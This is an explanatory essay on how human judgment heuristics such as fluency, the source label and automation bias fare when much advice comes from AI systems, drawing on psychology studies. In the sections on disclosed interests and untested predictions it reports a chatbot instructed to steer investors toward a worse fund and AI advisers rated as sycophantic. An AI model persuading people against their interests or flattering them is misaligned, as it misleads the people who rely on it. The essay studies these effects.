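# Human biases and heuristics in an environment of many AI systems

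## Human shortcuts and the surroundings they suit

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that uses little information and effort to reach a judgment. People use heuristics to pick a product, estimate a risk or decide whom to believe, and psychologists have studied them since the middle of the twentieth century. People developed their shortcuts for judging advice when every adviser was human. A good deal of advice now comes from AI advisers, which are any AI systems whose output a person may use in forming a judgment. Examples include a chatbot that answers a question about a rash, a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, and a search engine that puts a written summary above its links. Whether the old shortcuts still work on such output depends on the shortcut and on what "work" means, which psychologists disputed for decades before the question involved AI.

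### Bounded rationality

Traditional economic theory assumed that decision-makers know their situation well, have stable preferences and can calculate which action would bring the best result. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people performed these calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed simpler procedures that people might actually use. For instance, someone selling a house may settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before the next one comes. A seller who takes the first offer of at least $15,000 doesn't need to forecast all the offers that might follow.

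Simon called this satisficing, and it can save a lot of work. He tried a version of it on two chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal continuations of sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking only for lines that led towards clearly won positions, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

The general idea got the name "bounded rationality" two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon wanted an account of rational behaviour that fitted both the capacities of real organisms and the environments they live in, and he later compared the two to the blades of a pair of scissors. The environment is easy to forget, but how well a shortcut works depends on it. A threshold of $15,000 serves the seller well if houses on the street fetch about that much. If prices double and the seller keeps the old threshold, the seller may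 lose half the value of the house.

### Errors or adaptations

In *Judgment under uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) summed up the research programme known as heuristics and biases. They held that heuristics are generally useful but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. Their first example came from eyesight. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some merit within a single scene, because more distant objects look blurrier. But people tend to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air.

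A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of this kind from a stated standard. The standard may be accuracy, as with distance, or the rules of probability, as in most of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. In one of these, participants read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The starting odds of an engineer are 7 to 3 in the first group and 3 to 7 in the second, so by Bayes' rule the odds for the same sketch should differ by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44. Participants gave essentially the same estimates in both conditions. They judged by how much the sketch resembled their picture of an engineer, a shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman named representativeness. Participants used the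 proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but when they read one written to be useless (a married man of 30, able, motivated, popular with colleagues), they said 50% whichever group it came from.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, became the best-known critic of this programme. He and his colleagues repeated the engineer experiment but let participants draw the sketches blindly from an urn, so that they could see that the selection was random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants then no longer neglected the proportions. Changing the question also reduced errors in the "Linda" problem, in which people read about an outspoken woman with a concern for social justice. They tend to rate "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", although it cannot be. When another psychologist, Klaus Fiedler, asked which was more frequent instead of more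 probable, the share of people making the error fell from 77% to 27%.

These results show that an error can depend on how a mind and a task fit together, but the errors don't disappear. Over a quarter of people still got the Linda problem wrong, and plenty of information in daily life comes in the awkward form that Tversky and Kahneman used. Kahneman and Tversky thought their dispute with Gigerenzer was largely about words. In the encyclopedia's account, the two sides also disagree about what standard a judgment should meet.

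Todd and Gigerenzer set out the rival view, called ecological rationality, in *Environments That Make Us Smart* (2007). They argue that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to an environment, and that people using a simple rule can judge accurately when the rule fits how information is arranged around them. For example, a bird that picks insects off leaves does well where the leaves are full of insects but goes hungry where the insects are all in the air.

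Much of the evidence concerns a rule called Take-the-Best. A person using it to judge which of two cities is larger starts with the most reliable cue, perhaps whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, the person picks that city and stops. Otherwise the person tries the next cue, and guesses if no cue separates the two. On many data sets this rule predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together, especially when there were few known cases to learn from. The usual explanation is that a flexible method with little data fits chance patterns as well as real ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, collected such findings to argue that less information and less computation can improve accuracy.

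One good objection to Take-the-Best is that other researchers found standard machine-learning methods did just as well, so its lead over regression may have more to do with regression than with the rule. Another is that the rule can't be used until somebody has ranked the cues, which may be most of the work. Wallin and Gardenfors, commenting on this research, argued that the core of ecological rationality is the ability to learn which cues are relevant, not the individual heuristics. That ability seems the right thing to study for AI advice, because people come to an AI adviser with a ranking of cues that they learned from other people.

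### Cue validity and mismatch

In a 2025 review of biases relevant to AI safety, Roy-Stang and Davies report more than 200 known human biases, and note that some have several names and that nobody has a systematic way of grouping them. A list like this is little help in guessing which errors AI advisers will make worse, because that requires knowing which cue a shortcut depends on and how reliable that cue is.

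Cue validity is how well a cue tracks what people take it to show. In Take-the-Best, if the football cue separates 50 pairs of cities and points to the larger city in 45 of them, its validity is 90%. One could measure the validity of polish as a cue to correct advice in the same way, by collecting pairs of answers, one polished and one clumsy, in which only one is correct, and counting how often the polished one is correct.

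The psychologist Egon Brunswik worked out how a cue's validity and a person's use of the cue combine. In the linear version of his "lens model", and if what the cues leave unexplained is unrelated on the two sides, the correlation between a person's judgments and the truth is

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

where Rₑ is how well the available cues, taken together, predict the truth in those surroundings, Rₛ is how consistently the person applies their own weighting of the cues, and G is how closely that weighting matches the one that the surroundings call for. With all three at 0.9, the correlation is 0.73. Suppose the surroundings change and it falls to 0.24. If the reason is that G has dropped to 0.3, the person is weighing useful cues wrongly and can improve by learning new weights. If Rₑ has dropped to 0.3, no reweighting will help, because the cues themselves no longer carry the information,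 and the person needs a different cue or a direct check of the answer. The model is a simplification, since people faced with more than about three cues tend to fall back on simpler rules, but the two kinds of trouble call for different remedies.

A mismatch occurs when a heuristic relies on a cue that was valid where the heuristic formed but is no longer valid where people use it. For example, someone who learned to judge distance in dry mountain air and then moves to a foggy coast faces a mismatch until they adjust.

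Some mismatches may result from natural selection. In *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, Lim, Yong and Tan (2025) apply to AI the idea that human minds evolved without many modern stimuli. They write mainly about motives, such as status, self-protection and finding a mate, and expect some features of AI to suit those motives and others to clash with them. Evolved dispositions take many generations to change, so people can at best learn to correct for them.

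There is more hope of correcting mismatches that come from learned shortcuts. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so the habit of treating polished prose as a sign of a competent author must be largely learned, even if it builds on older instincts about confident speech. People can revise a learned shortcut if they find out when it has failed them, but that can be hard. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a restaurant knows by the end of the evening whether the advice was good, while someone who asks about the causes of a war may never find out.

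One can explain almost any mistake as a mismatch afterwards by imagining a past in which it would have been sensible. Researchers who want evidence of a mismatch therefore have to name the cue, and what people take it to show, before they look at the errors. They have to measure the cue's validity among both human and AI advisers and find that it is lower among the AI advisers. They also have to show that people still rely on the cue, ideally by varying it while holding the accuracy of the advice fixed, and that doing so leads to worse judgments, by a stated standard, than something else people could have done.

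Some findings would count against a mismatch between a shortcut and its surroundings. If people make the same error as often with human advisers, the error is an ordinary bias that AI did not create. If readers stop trusting polished text once they know that a machine wrote it, polish is no longer a valid cue, but no harm follows. Gigerenzer's urn also suggests changing the surroundings without changing the people, to see whether the error goes away. If the mismatch is learned, quick feedback should reduce it too.

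### What changes when AI advisers are common

The most obvious change is that fluent text now takes almost no effort to produce. A clear, detailed and well-organised answer used to take time and usually some knowledge to write, so readers could treat polish as modest evidence of both. An AI system can produce a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. This weakens one of the cues for epistemic vigilance, the mental processes people use to judge whether to doubt what others tell them.

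Consulting more AI advisers also doesn't guarantee more independent advice. Anyone can put a question to five chatbots in a few minutes, but the five may have learned from much the same text, and two of them may run on the same model under different brand names. Tversky and Kahneman described why consistent evidence can mislead. People feel surer predicting the final average of a student whose first-year grades are all Bs than that of a student with many As and Cs, because consistency inspires confidence. But evidence is often consistent because it is redundant, and redundant inputs support less accurate predictions than independent inputs of the same validity. How much the agreement of five chatbots should count therefore depends on their error correlation, the degree to which they are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.

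Experience with people also gives a rough idea of where an adviser will fail. For example, someone who can do hard sums can nearly always do easy ones. AI systems do not reliably follow that pattern. A system may answer a specialist's question correctly and then fail on one that most adults would get right.

A chatbot can answer within seconds, on almost any subject and at any hour, whereas Simon's house seller may wait weeks for an offer and has time to think about what the house is worth. The chatbot's answer usually looks acceptable, so a person who satisfices will often stop there. Among professionals, the same temptation appears as automation bias, the tendency to use an automated output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. And since a person can request more text, code or analysis in a minute than they could check in a day, even a conscientious reader has to decide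 what to leave unchecked, and will probably use some shortcut to do so.

An AI adviser may still be right much more often than the person asking, even when its mistakes are strange and the quality of its writing doesn't show whether it is right. In that case, simply following its advice is a decent heuristic.

### When following an AI is a mistake

Some arithmetic makes this exact. Reliance means letting AI advice determine or shift one's judgment, as measured by what people do and not by how much they say they trust the system. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the person's final answer is right when the AI is right, and *q*₀ the probability that it is right when the AI is wrong. Then

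accuracy = *a*·*q*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*q*₀

Suppose a person working alone is right 60% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, so the person is just as accurate on questions the AI gets wrong as on those it gets right.

| What the person does | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Follows the AI on a random 80% of questions | 0.92 | 0.12 | 80% |
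| Corrects 30% of wrong answers but spoils 10% of right ones | 0.90 | 0.30 | 81% |
| Always follows the AI | 1.00 | 0.00 | 85% |
| Always picks the right answer if either of them has it | 1.00 | 0.60 | 94% |

Always following the AI is more accurate than sometimes overriding it, unless the person is good at spotting its mistakes. The person who corrects 30% of the wrong answers still ends up below 85%, because they also spoil some right answers, and right answers outnumber wrong ones by 85 to 15. To do better than always following the AI, that person would have to be nearly six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to be above 19. Frequent reliance is therefore not an error in itself, and it is the best policy for someone who cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

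The gap between 85% and 94% is due to overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong and one's own judgment or the available evidence would have done better. Out of 100 questions, the AI gets 15 wrong, and the person alone would have got nine of those right. Following the AI on the other six doesn't lower the score, at least if the person had no better evidence to consult. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right and better than one's own judgment. The person who ignores the AI altogether loses 34 points this way. The 94% maximum assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. If the person tends to make mistakes on the same questions as the AI and is right on just 30% of the ones it gets wrong, even choosing perfectly between the two answers yields only 89.5%.

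How often people follow an AI is weak evidence of which of these failures they commit. Suppose an AI is right on 85 of 100 questions, and two people each end up with its answer on 90. One person departs from it on nine questions where it is wrong, answering each correctly, and on one where it is right, and so scores 93. The other departs from it on ten questions where it is right and scores 75.

The figure for *a* also needs care, because it is an average over many questions. Tversky and Kahneman posed a problem about a witness who identifies the colour of taxis correctly 80% of the time, in a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% blue. The witness says that the taxi in a night-time accident was blue. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 blue taxis and mistake 17 green ones for blue, so the chance that the taxi was blue is 12 in 29, or about 41%. Most people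 put it at 80%. Critics reply that the right answer depends on how witnesses come to make mistakes, which the problem leaves out. The same objection applies to AI advisers, because knowing that a system is right 85% of the time is not enough to determine how far to believe it when it reports something rare.

Overreliance therefore has to be measured on the cases where the AI is wrong, by comparing how people do with its advice to how they or similar people do on those cases without it. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a test of 20 questions contains only about three such cases. Experimenters can add more wrong answers, but then overall accuracy in the experiment doesn't predict accuracy in use. Suppose people keep 98% of the right answers and correct 20% of the wrong ones. In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, they score 59%, slightly below the 60% they would score alone, so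 the AI looks harmful. With the real system they would score 86%. Even *q*₀ may not carry over exactly, since people who see many wrong answers may become warier than they would be in daily use.

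## Judging a source by how it sounds

People who ask for advice often can't check the answer, because someone who knew enough to check it might not have needed to ask. They can still judge the adviser. A person who hesitates, dodges a question or earns a commission on a sale gives listeners a reason for caution, and most of them notice these signs quickly and easily.

### Epistemic vigilance

The best-known account of this ability is *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by a group led by the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber. People depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them so freely that listening would stop being worthwhile. Sperber, Clément and colleagues proposed that humans therefore have mental mechanisms for checking what they hear. They compared these mechanisms to how people walk through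 a crowd. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide and hardly think about it, but they keep watching and react at once if somebody swerves.

Listeners compare a claim with what they already believe, and they also judge whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already prefer to believe a kind informant over an unkind one, although children only begin to recognise lies at about four. Adults also judge speakers by their record and manner. Hesitation suggests doubt, and a doctor who says "you should see a cardiologist about that" shows that they know the limits of their own knowledge.

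In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Andrew Maynard (2026) of Arizona State University describes vigilance as asymmetric, in that people search for reasons to doubt and provisionally accept whatever gives them none. Evaluating every statement thoroughly would take far too long. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to the station usually sets off in the direction the stranger points. The traveller isn't being gullible, because they would have asked someone else if the stranger had shrugged or paused for a long time.

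Judging speakers by how they sound works partly because speakers know that others are checking. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) defends the view that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of listeners' vigilance. A friend who confidently gives bad advice may lose some standing, but a chatbot has no friendships to lose, and the company behind it loses customers only over errors that those customers notice.

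### Honest non-signals

Maynard argues that conversational AI may get past these checks without deceiving anyone. A chatbot really is fluent and helpful, and it has no personal stake in whether the user believes it. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals" because they are real but do not carry the information they would in a person.

| Trait | What it suggests in a person | Why it suggests less in an AI system |
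|---|---|---|
| Fluent, organised prose | Knowledge and careful thought | The system writes equally well when it is wrong |
| Attention to the user's exact situation | Effort, and so some concern | Tailoring an answer costs almost nothing |
| Warmth | Goodwill, at some cost to the helper | Training favours agreeable answers |
| No visible self-interest | No motive to mislead | The system can be wrong without any motive |

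People already ignore many claims that take little effort to make, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in town. Maynard gives several reasons why they may not treat an AI answer the same way: it looks as though it took effort, it addresses the question they asked, and no seller is present to remind them to be careful.

Maynard's argument is persuasive about fluency but weaker elsewhere. The company that runs an AI system may have products to sell, even if the system itself has no interests. Maynard also holds that language models do not naturally signal uncertainty, but developers can train a system to hedge more often on answers that are likely to be wrong, which makes its hedges informative. He suggests that even a perfectly accurate AI could do harm by making people less vigilant. If accuracy is the standard, following such an AI is never a mistake, so the harm would have to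 come later, when people brought the same habits to a worse source.

### How much a fluent answer is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the loss. Suppose that 80% of people who know a subject speak about it fluently, as do 30% of people who don't. (These figures are invented.) A listener who starts out thinking that a speaker is as likely as not to be informed, and then hears a fluent answer, should conclude

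P(informed | fluent) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%

If the answer is halting, the chance that the speaker is informed is 22%. Out of 100 speakers, half of them informed, a listener who believes the fluent ones and dismisses the rest judges 75 correctly. These are the 40 informed speakers who are fluent and the 35 uninformed speakers who are halting.

Suppose an AI adviser is right half the time and always fluent. The chance of sounding fluent rises from 0.8 to 1 for right answers and from 0.3 to 1 for wrong ones, so a fluent answer is still only 50% likely to be right. A listener who keeps the old rule believes every answer and judges only 50 out of 100 correctly, while feeling 73% sure of each. Most of the harm comes from wrong answers no longer sounding halting, which used to warn the listener.

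With a better AI, one that is right 90% of the time rather than half the time, the same habit raises the listener's confidence from 90% to 96%. Believing the answer is still sensible, but the listener expects one error in 25 answers when there is actually one in 10, and so may skip a check worth making.

Fluent AI text also makes fluency a weaker sign that a human author is informed. Suppose that half of what someone reads comes from AI systems, that these are always fluent and no better informed than the human authors, and that the reader can't tell which is which. Then 90% of the informed texts and 65% of the uninformed ones are fluent, so fluency raises the probability that a text is informed from 50% to only 58%. If readers could identify the human texts, fluency would still raise that probability to 73% for those texts, as it did before.

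### Ease, length and confidence

Psychologists have long known that people treat how easily they take in a statement as a sign that it is true, a tendency called the fluency heuristic. Experimenters usually make a statement easier to take in by repeating it. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a false statement made it seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. Nadarevic and Aßfalg found in *Unveiling the Truth* (2017) that warning people about the effect reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

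Maynard relies on this research, but it supports the argument only by analogy. A sentence someone has read before is easy to understand whether it is written well or badly, so these experiments do not show how much readers trust a claim because it is well written.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such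 as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

So people use length and hesitation as cues when judging machines, too. But neither experiment included equally wordy or equally confident human advisers, so people may make the same errors when the adviser is human.

### Telling AI text from human text

A reader who could recognise AI text could at least decide to ignore its polish. In early experiments, reported in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) showed 4,600 people personal profiles of the kind found on dating, job and home-rental sites. Participants could not tell which ones a language model had written. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but a model trained on human writing uses these too. By selecting for such features, the researchers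 produced AI profiles that participants judged human more often than profiles written by people.

Later work suggests that practice helps a good deal. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked such users to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or an AI. The majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article. They had learned better cues than pronouns, such as stock vocabulary and formulaic structure. These cues differ between models and change with each generation, so people probably need to keep relearning them.

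Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show whether the text was true. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) tested how credible readers found accurate and false AI text when the style and length were the same. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, wrote three conversations about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one was mildly pseudoscientific and claimed that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one was more extreme and claimed that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign nerve pathways. Each of 99 Polish students read one conversation. On a seven-point scale of credibility, the accurate version averaged 5.30, the mild one 3.73 and the extreme one 3.36. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

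About 62% of the students said that an AI had taken part in the conversation. That figure is poor evidence of their skill at detecting AI, because every conversation involved one and a student who always suspected an AI would have scored 100%. In the credibility ratings, students who could get no help from style still marked down the nonsense, so they were vigilant about content. But brain detoxification is easy to recognise as nonsense, and a wrong dose in an otherwise sound answer is much harder to notice. The study was also small, with only 33 students in each group.

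### What the label "AI" does

Sometimes people know that advice comes from a machine because a label says so. To measure what the label does, researchers often use a judge–adviser experiment. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate, which yields

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 60 kg, is told 80 and settles on 70, they have moved halfway toward the advice and so given it a weight of 0.5. Researchers can isolate the effect of a source label by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source.

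Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The pattern held for estimates from a photograph and for forecasts of which songs would become popular. It was weaker among professional forecasters and when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier hint of the pattern in a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and others, in which people agreed more with the same argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system".

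The label can also mislead people. In an experiment with real payoffs, reported in *Trust and Reliance on AI* (2024), Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck found that simply knowing advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment. This is overreliance, whereas algorithm appreciation on its own may just reflect a reasonable guess that computers are good at estimating.

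Other experiments point the opposite way. Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, told some of 3,600 US participants that a financial analyst's forecast incorporated AI. Those participants changed their expectations less, apparently because they found the forecast less credible. A meta-analysis that the American Marketing Association describes in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* also found a strong preference for human advice.

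Yet studies also keep finding algorithm appreciation. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues found it in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) ran three experiments with 1,176 people and real payoffs, and participants followed investment recommendations more often when they came from ChatGPT than when they came from a financial professional.

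Readers also have to notice a label for it to work. In a German experiment described in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026), a note attributing a short nutrition text to AI made no meaningful difference to how people rated it. Only about 42% of those who saw the labelled version reported that it had mentioned any source.

### Preferring people but listening to machines

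Some of these results may conflict because the studies asked different questions, since the adviser people prefer may not be the one who influences them most. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes measured preference and influence separately in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then made a provisional investment decision with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount they invested. The AI advice moved them about as much as the human advice did. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by the AI.

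*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, an earlier report from the same project, covers two studies with 716 participants. Participants again used the two kinds of advice similarly overall, but those with strong preferences made better use of information from the source they preferred. The studies ran for 32 and 26 rounds of investment, according to a conference poster by Musso and Kappes (2023).

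Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or profitable. If the human and the AI gave equally good advice, people were right to give both the same weight, and their stated preference was less sensible than what they did. The finding still undermines the idea that disliking AI protects people from its influence. It also means that surveys of trust are a poor guide to how much people rely on AI.

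The preference seems to have a lot to do with goodwill. In experiments that PsyPost describes in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*, people imagined receiving investment advice from a romantic partner, an AI, or a partner who had used an AI. They were more willing to listen when the partner was involved, and feeling that the adviser cared mattered more than the adviser's analytic ability. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a field experiment at a bank, where customers took up AI-based advice more readily when a human adviser was involved, largely because the human's presence made the advice more emotionally appealing. A caring human may add little to the quality of a forecast, so this cue can also mislead people into favouring human advice.

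### Advice with a disclosed interest

Maynard's argument rests partly on the absence of a visible motive. If that absence keeps people from being vigilant, revealing a motive should make them more vigilant. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested a very similar idea in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants chose between two virtual index funds and earned more if they chose well. One fund was better in every possible outcome, though this was not obvious at a glance (University of Bayreuth, 2026). Some participants decided alone, while others consulted a chatbot, or a human adviser with a financial incentive to promote one of the funds.

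Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that among the experiment's 3,700 participants, the share choosing the better fund fell from 64% to 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse one, and rose by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better one. On those figures, a chatbot would have to recommend the better fund at least 60% of the time before its users did better than people choosing alone. The paid human advisers also swayed people, but significantly less.

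Some participants learned that a bank provided the chatbot and had an interest in their choice, but they followed it just as much as the others did. This result weakens the case for disclosure rules. It also counts against one part of Maynard's explanation, since the chatbot's influence evidently did not depend on its seeming disinterested. Perhaps participants forgot the disclosure once the chatbot began giving reasons that seemed good. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade, so the 34% figure does not estimate how much ordinary chatbot mistakes affect people.

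### Are people too hard to persuade?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, presents the main evidence against the view that people are easily fooled. He argues that mass persuasion usually fails. Propaganda, advertising and missionary campaigns have mostly had small effects, and people are especially wary of new claims that conflict with what they believe or come from unfamiliar sources. In his view, people are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information.

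A recent experiment with chatbots fits that picture. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a real donation after talking to an AI, after talking to another person, or with no advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. The AI advisers also offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three conditions. Sounding trustworthy evidently isn't enough to change what people do with their money, at least when they already have a view about giving it away. (If some advisers encouraged giving and others discouraged it, their effects could also have cancelled out in the average.)

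Maynard knows of Mercier's evidence but counters it with *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues. In this study of nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models, conversations with AI shifted political attitudes, though Maynard concedes that the shifts were short-term and on specific topics. The most persuasive conversations were full of factual claims, which is roughly what Mercier would predict, since he thinks people respond to reasons. But the changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

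Mercier's evidence mostly concerns unsolicited messages on matters where people already had opinions. A person who consults a chatbot about two unfamiliar funds has asked for help and has little to compare the answer with. That may be why a chatbot moved investors by 30 points in one experiment but did not move donors in another, though the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. The objection refutes the broad claim that AI stops people from being vigilant, but the danger still looks greatest where people have no opinion and cannot easily form one.

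### Learning new cues

People learned to discount advertising over the twentieth century, and Maynard accepts that they may learn to discount AI fluency too. Much of vigilance comes from experience and teaching. Maynard expects fluency to have weaker effects on users who have been warned, face high stakes, know the subject well, compare several sources or get clear feedback about errors. The fund experiment fits part of this expectation poorly, because money was at stake and people knew about the bank's interest.

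Learning to discount advertising was also easier. Advertisements are usually recognisable, and anyone who has bought a disappointing product has had some feedback. A chatbot's good answers look like its bad ones, and many of its errors are never discovered. Readers may well learn to ignore polish, but that only stops them from being overconfident. To tell right answers from wrong ones, they need a cue that differs between the two. Suppose an AI hedges on 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A reader who starts out thinking an answer is 50% likely to be right should lower that to 20% if the AI hedges and raise it to 60% if it doesn't. Users could learn to rely on such a cue if developers kept it stable from one version to the next.

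Experience can improve people's opinions of AI as well as lower them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people viewed AI's ethical advice more favourably once they had seen how good it could be. That is progress only if the advice they see later is equally good.

### Untested predictions

Maynard offers the hypothesis as a source of experiments and says that nobody has yet tested it directly. One prediction is that AI text gains more credibility from its fluency than equally fluent human text does. Researchers could test this by giving people polished and clumsy versions of the same answers, some of them wrong, and varying whether the stated author is a person or an AI. Another prediction is that people are slower to notice flattery from a machine than from a person. Cheung's participants apparently noticed some flattery, since they rated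 the AI advisers as more sycophantic than the human ones, but they still found the AI advisers more trustworthy. It is also unclear how quickly people can learn to be suitably sceptical of AI, or which cues they would learn.

Maynard predicts that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others. They use AI more, and they may be too sure that they would catch its mistakes. An expert programmer might spot every invented function name but not notice that the AI had steered them towards a poor design. Clever people are also good at defending what they already think. He cites work by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which more numerate people were more politically polarised because they used their skill selectively.

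Maynard calls this speculation, and the related evidence is mixed. Stradi and Verdickt found that investors who knew more about AI responded more to AI forecasts, but that is only a weakness if the forecasts are bad. Among the Polish students, those who scored higher on intellectual humility rated the pseudoscience lower and the accurate text about the same, which fits the worry about overconfidence. But sophisticated people can also be humble, and the frequent ChatGPT users were very good at recognising AI text, which suggests that exposure can improve judgment.

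A direct test would measure overreliance separately in experts and novices. The researchers would have to define "more vulnerable" in advance. If wrong advice lowers experts' accuracy from 90% to 70% and novices' from 50% to 35%, the experts have lost more points, but they are still right twice as often as the novices.

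## Automation bias in professional decisions

Unlike a person asking a chatbot, a professional usually has the raw evidence and the training to judge it. A radiologist who receives a wrong suggestion about a mammogram (a breast X-ray) can look at the image. Lawmakers count on such checks, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-risk fields such as healthcare. But professionals also work under time pressure with tools that are usually right, and psychologists have found since the 1990s that such tools can lead them to make mistakes they would not have made alone.

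### From the cockpit to the clinic

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in their work on pilots and automated aids. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) quotes a definition in which the output of such an aid becomes a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". The cue is whether the system has raised an alarm. In a well-built cockpit this cue is usually right, so pilots learn to depend on it and may still do so on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

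A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning has made a commission error, the term for acting on wrong automated advice. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a real fire that set off no warning, is an omission error. Omission errors are probably harder to prevent, because a false alarm at least directs the pilot to an engine they can inspect, while a missing alarm gives them no particular place to look.

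According to *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because imperfect guidance made crews complacent. Skitka and her colleagues argued that automated cues made people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they had.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed much of this research in 2010. They treated automation bias and complacency, the poor monitoring of a system that seems reliable, as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the evidence from healthcare in 2012. They proposed counting "negative consultations", in which someone starts with the right answer and changes it because of wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that such changes occurred at rates of 6% to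 11% in the studies Goddard's group covered. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice raised the chance of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. A relative increase of that size would turn 20 wrong decisions in 100 into about 25.

Negative consultations are a convenient measure because the advice fairly clearly caused the error. But measuring them requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, and many real systems show the advice first. Someone who has already written down a diagnosis may be harder to sway than someone who has not formed one.

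### Where attention goes

According to the explanation based on attention, a person with several tasks can't watch everything. If an aid has been right for weeks, checking its output against the raw evidence seems pointless, so the person spends the time on other tasks. They then notice fewer of the aid's errors, which makes it seem even more reliable and gives them still less reason to check.

If this is correct, people should miss more errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when it is erratic, because an erratic aid keeps them alert. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found this pattern. But the explanation fits best when people are doing several tasks at once, and Rosbach and colleagues point to evidence of automation bias in people who had only one. Perhaps checking is sometimes too complicated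 even for people who have time for it.

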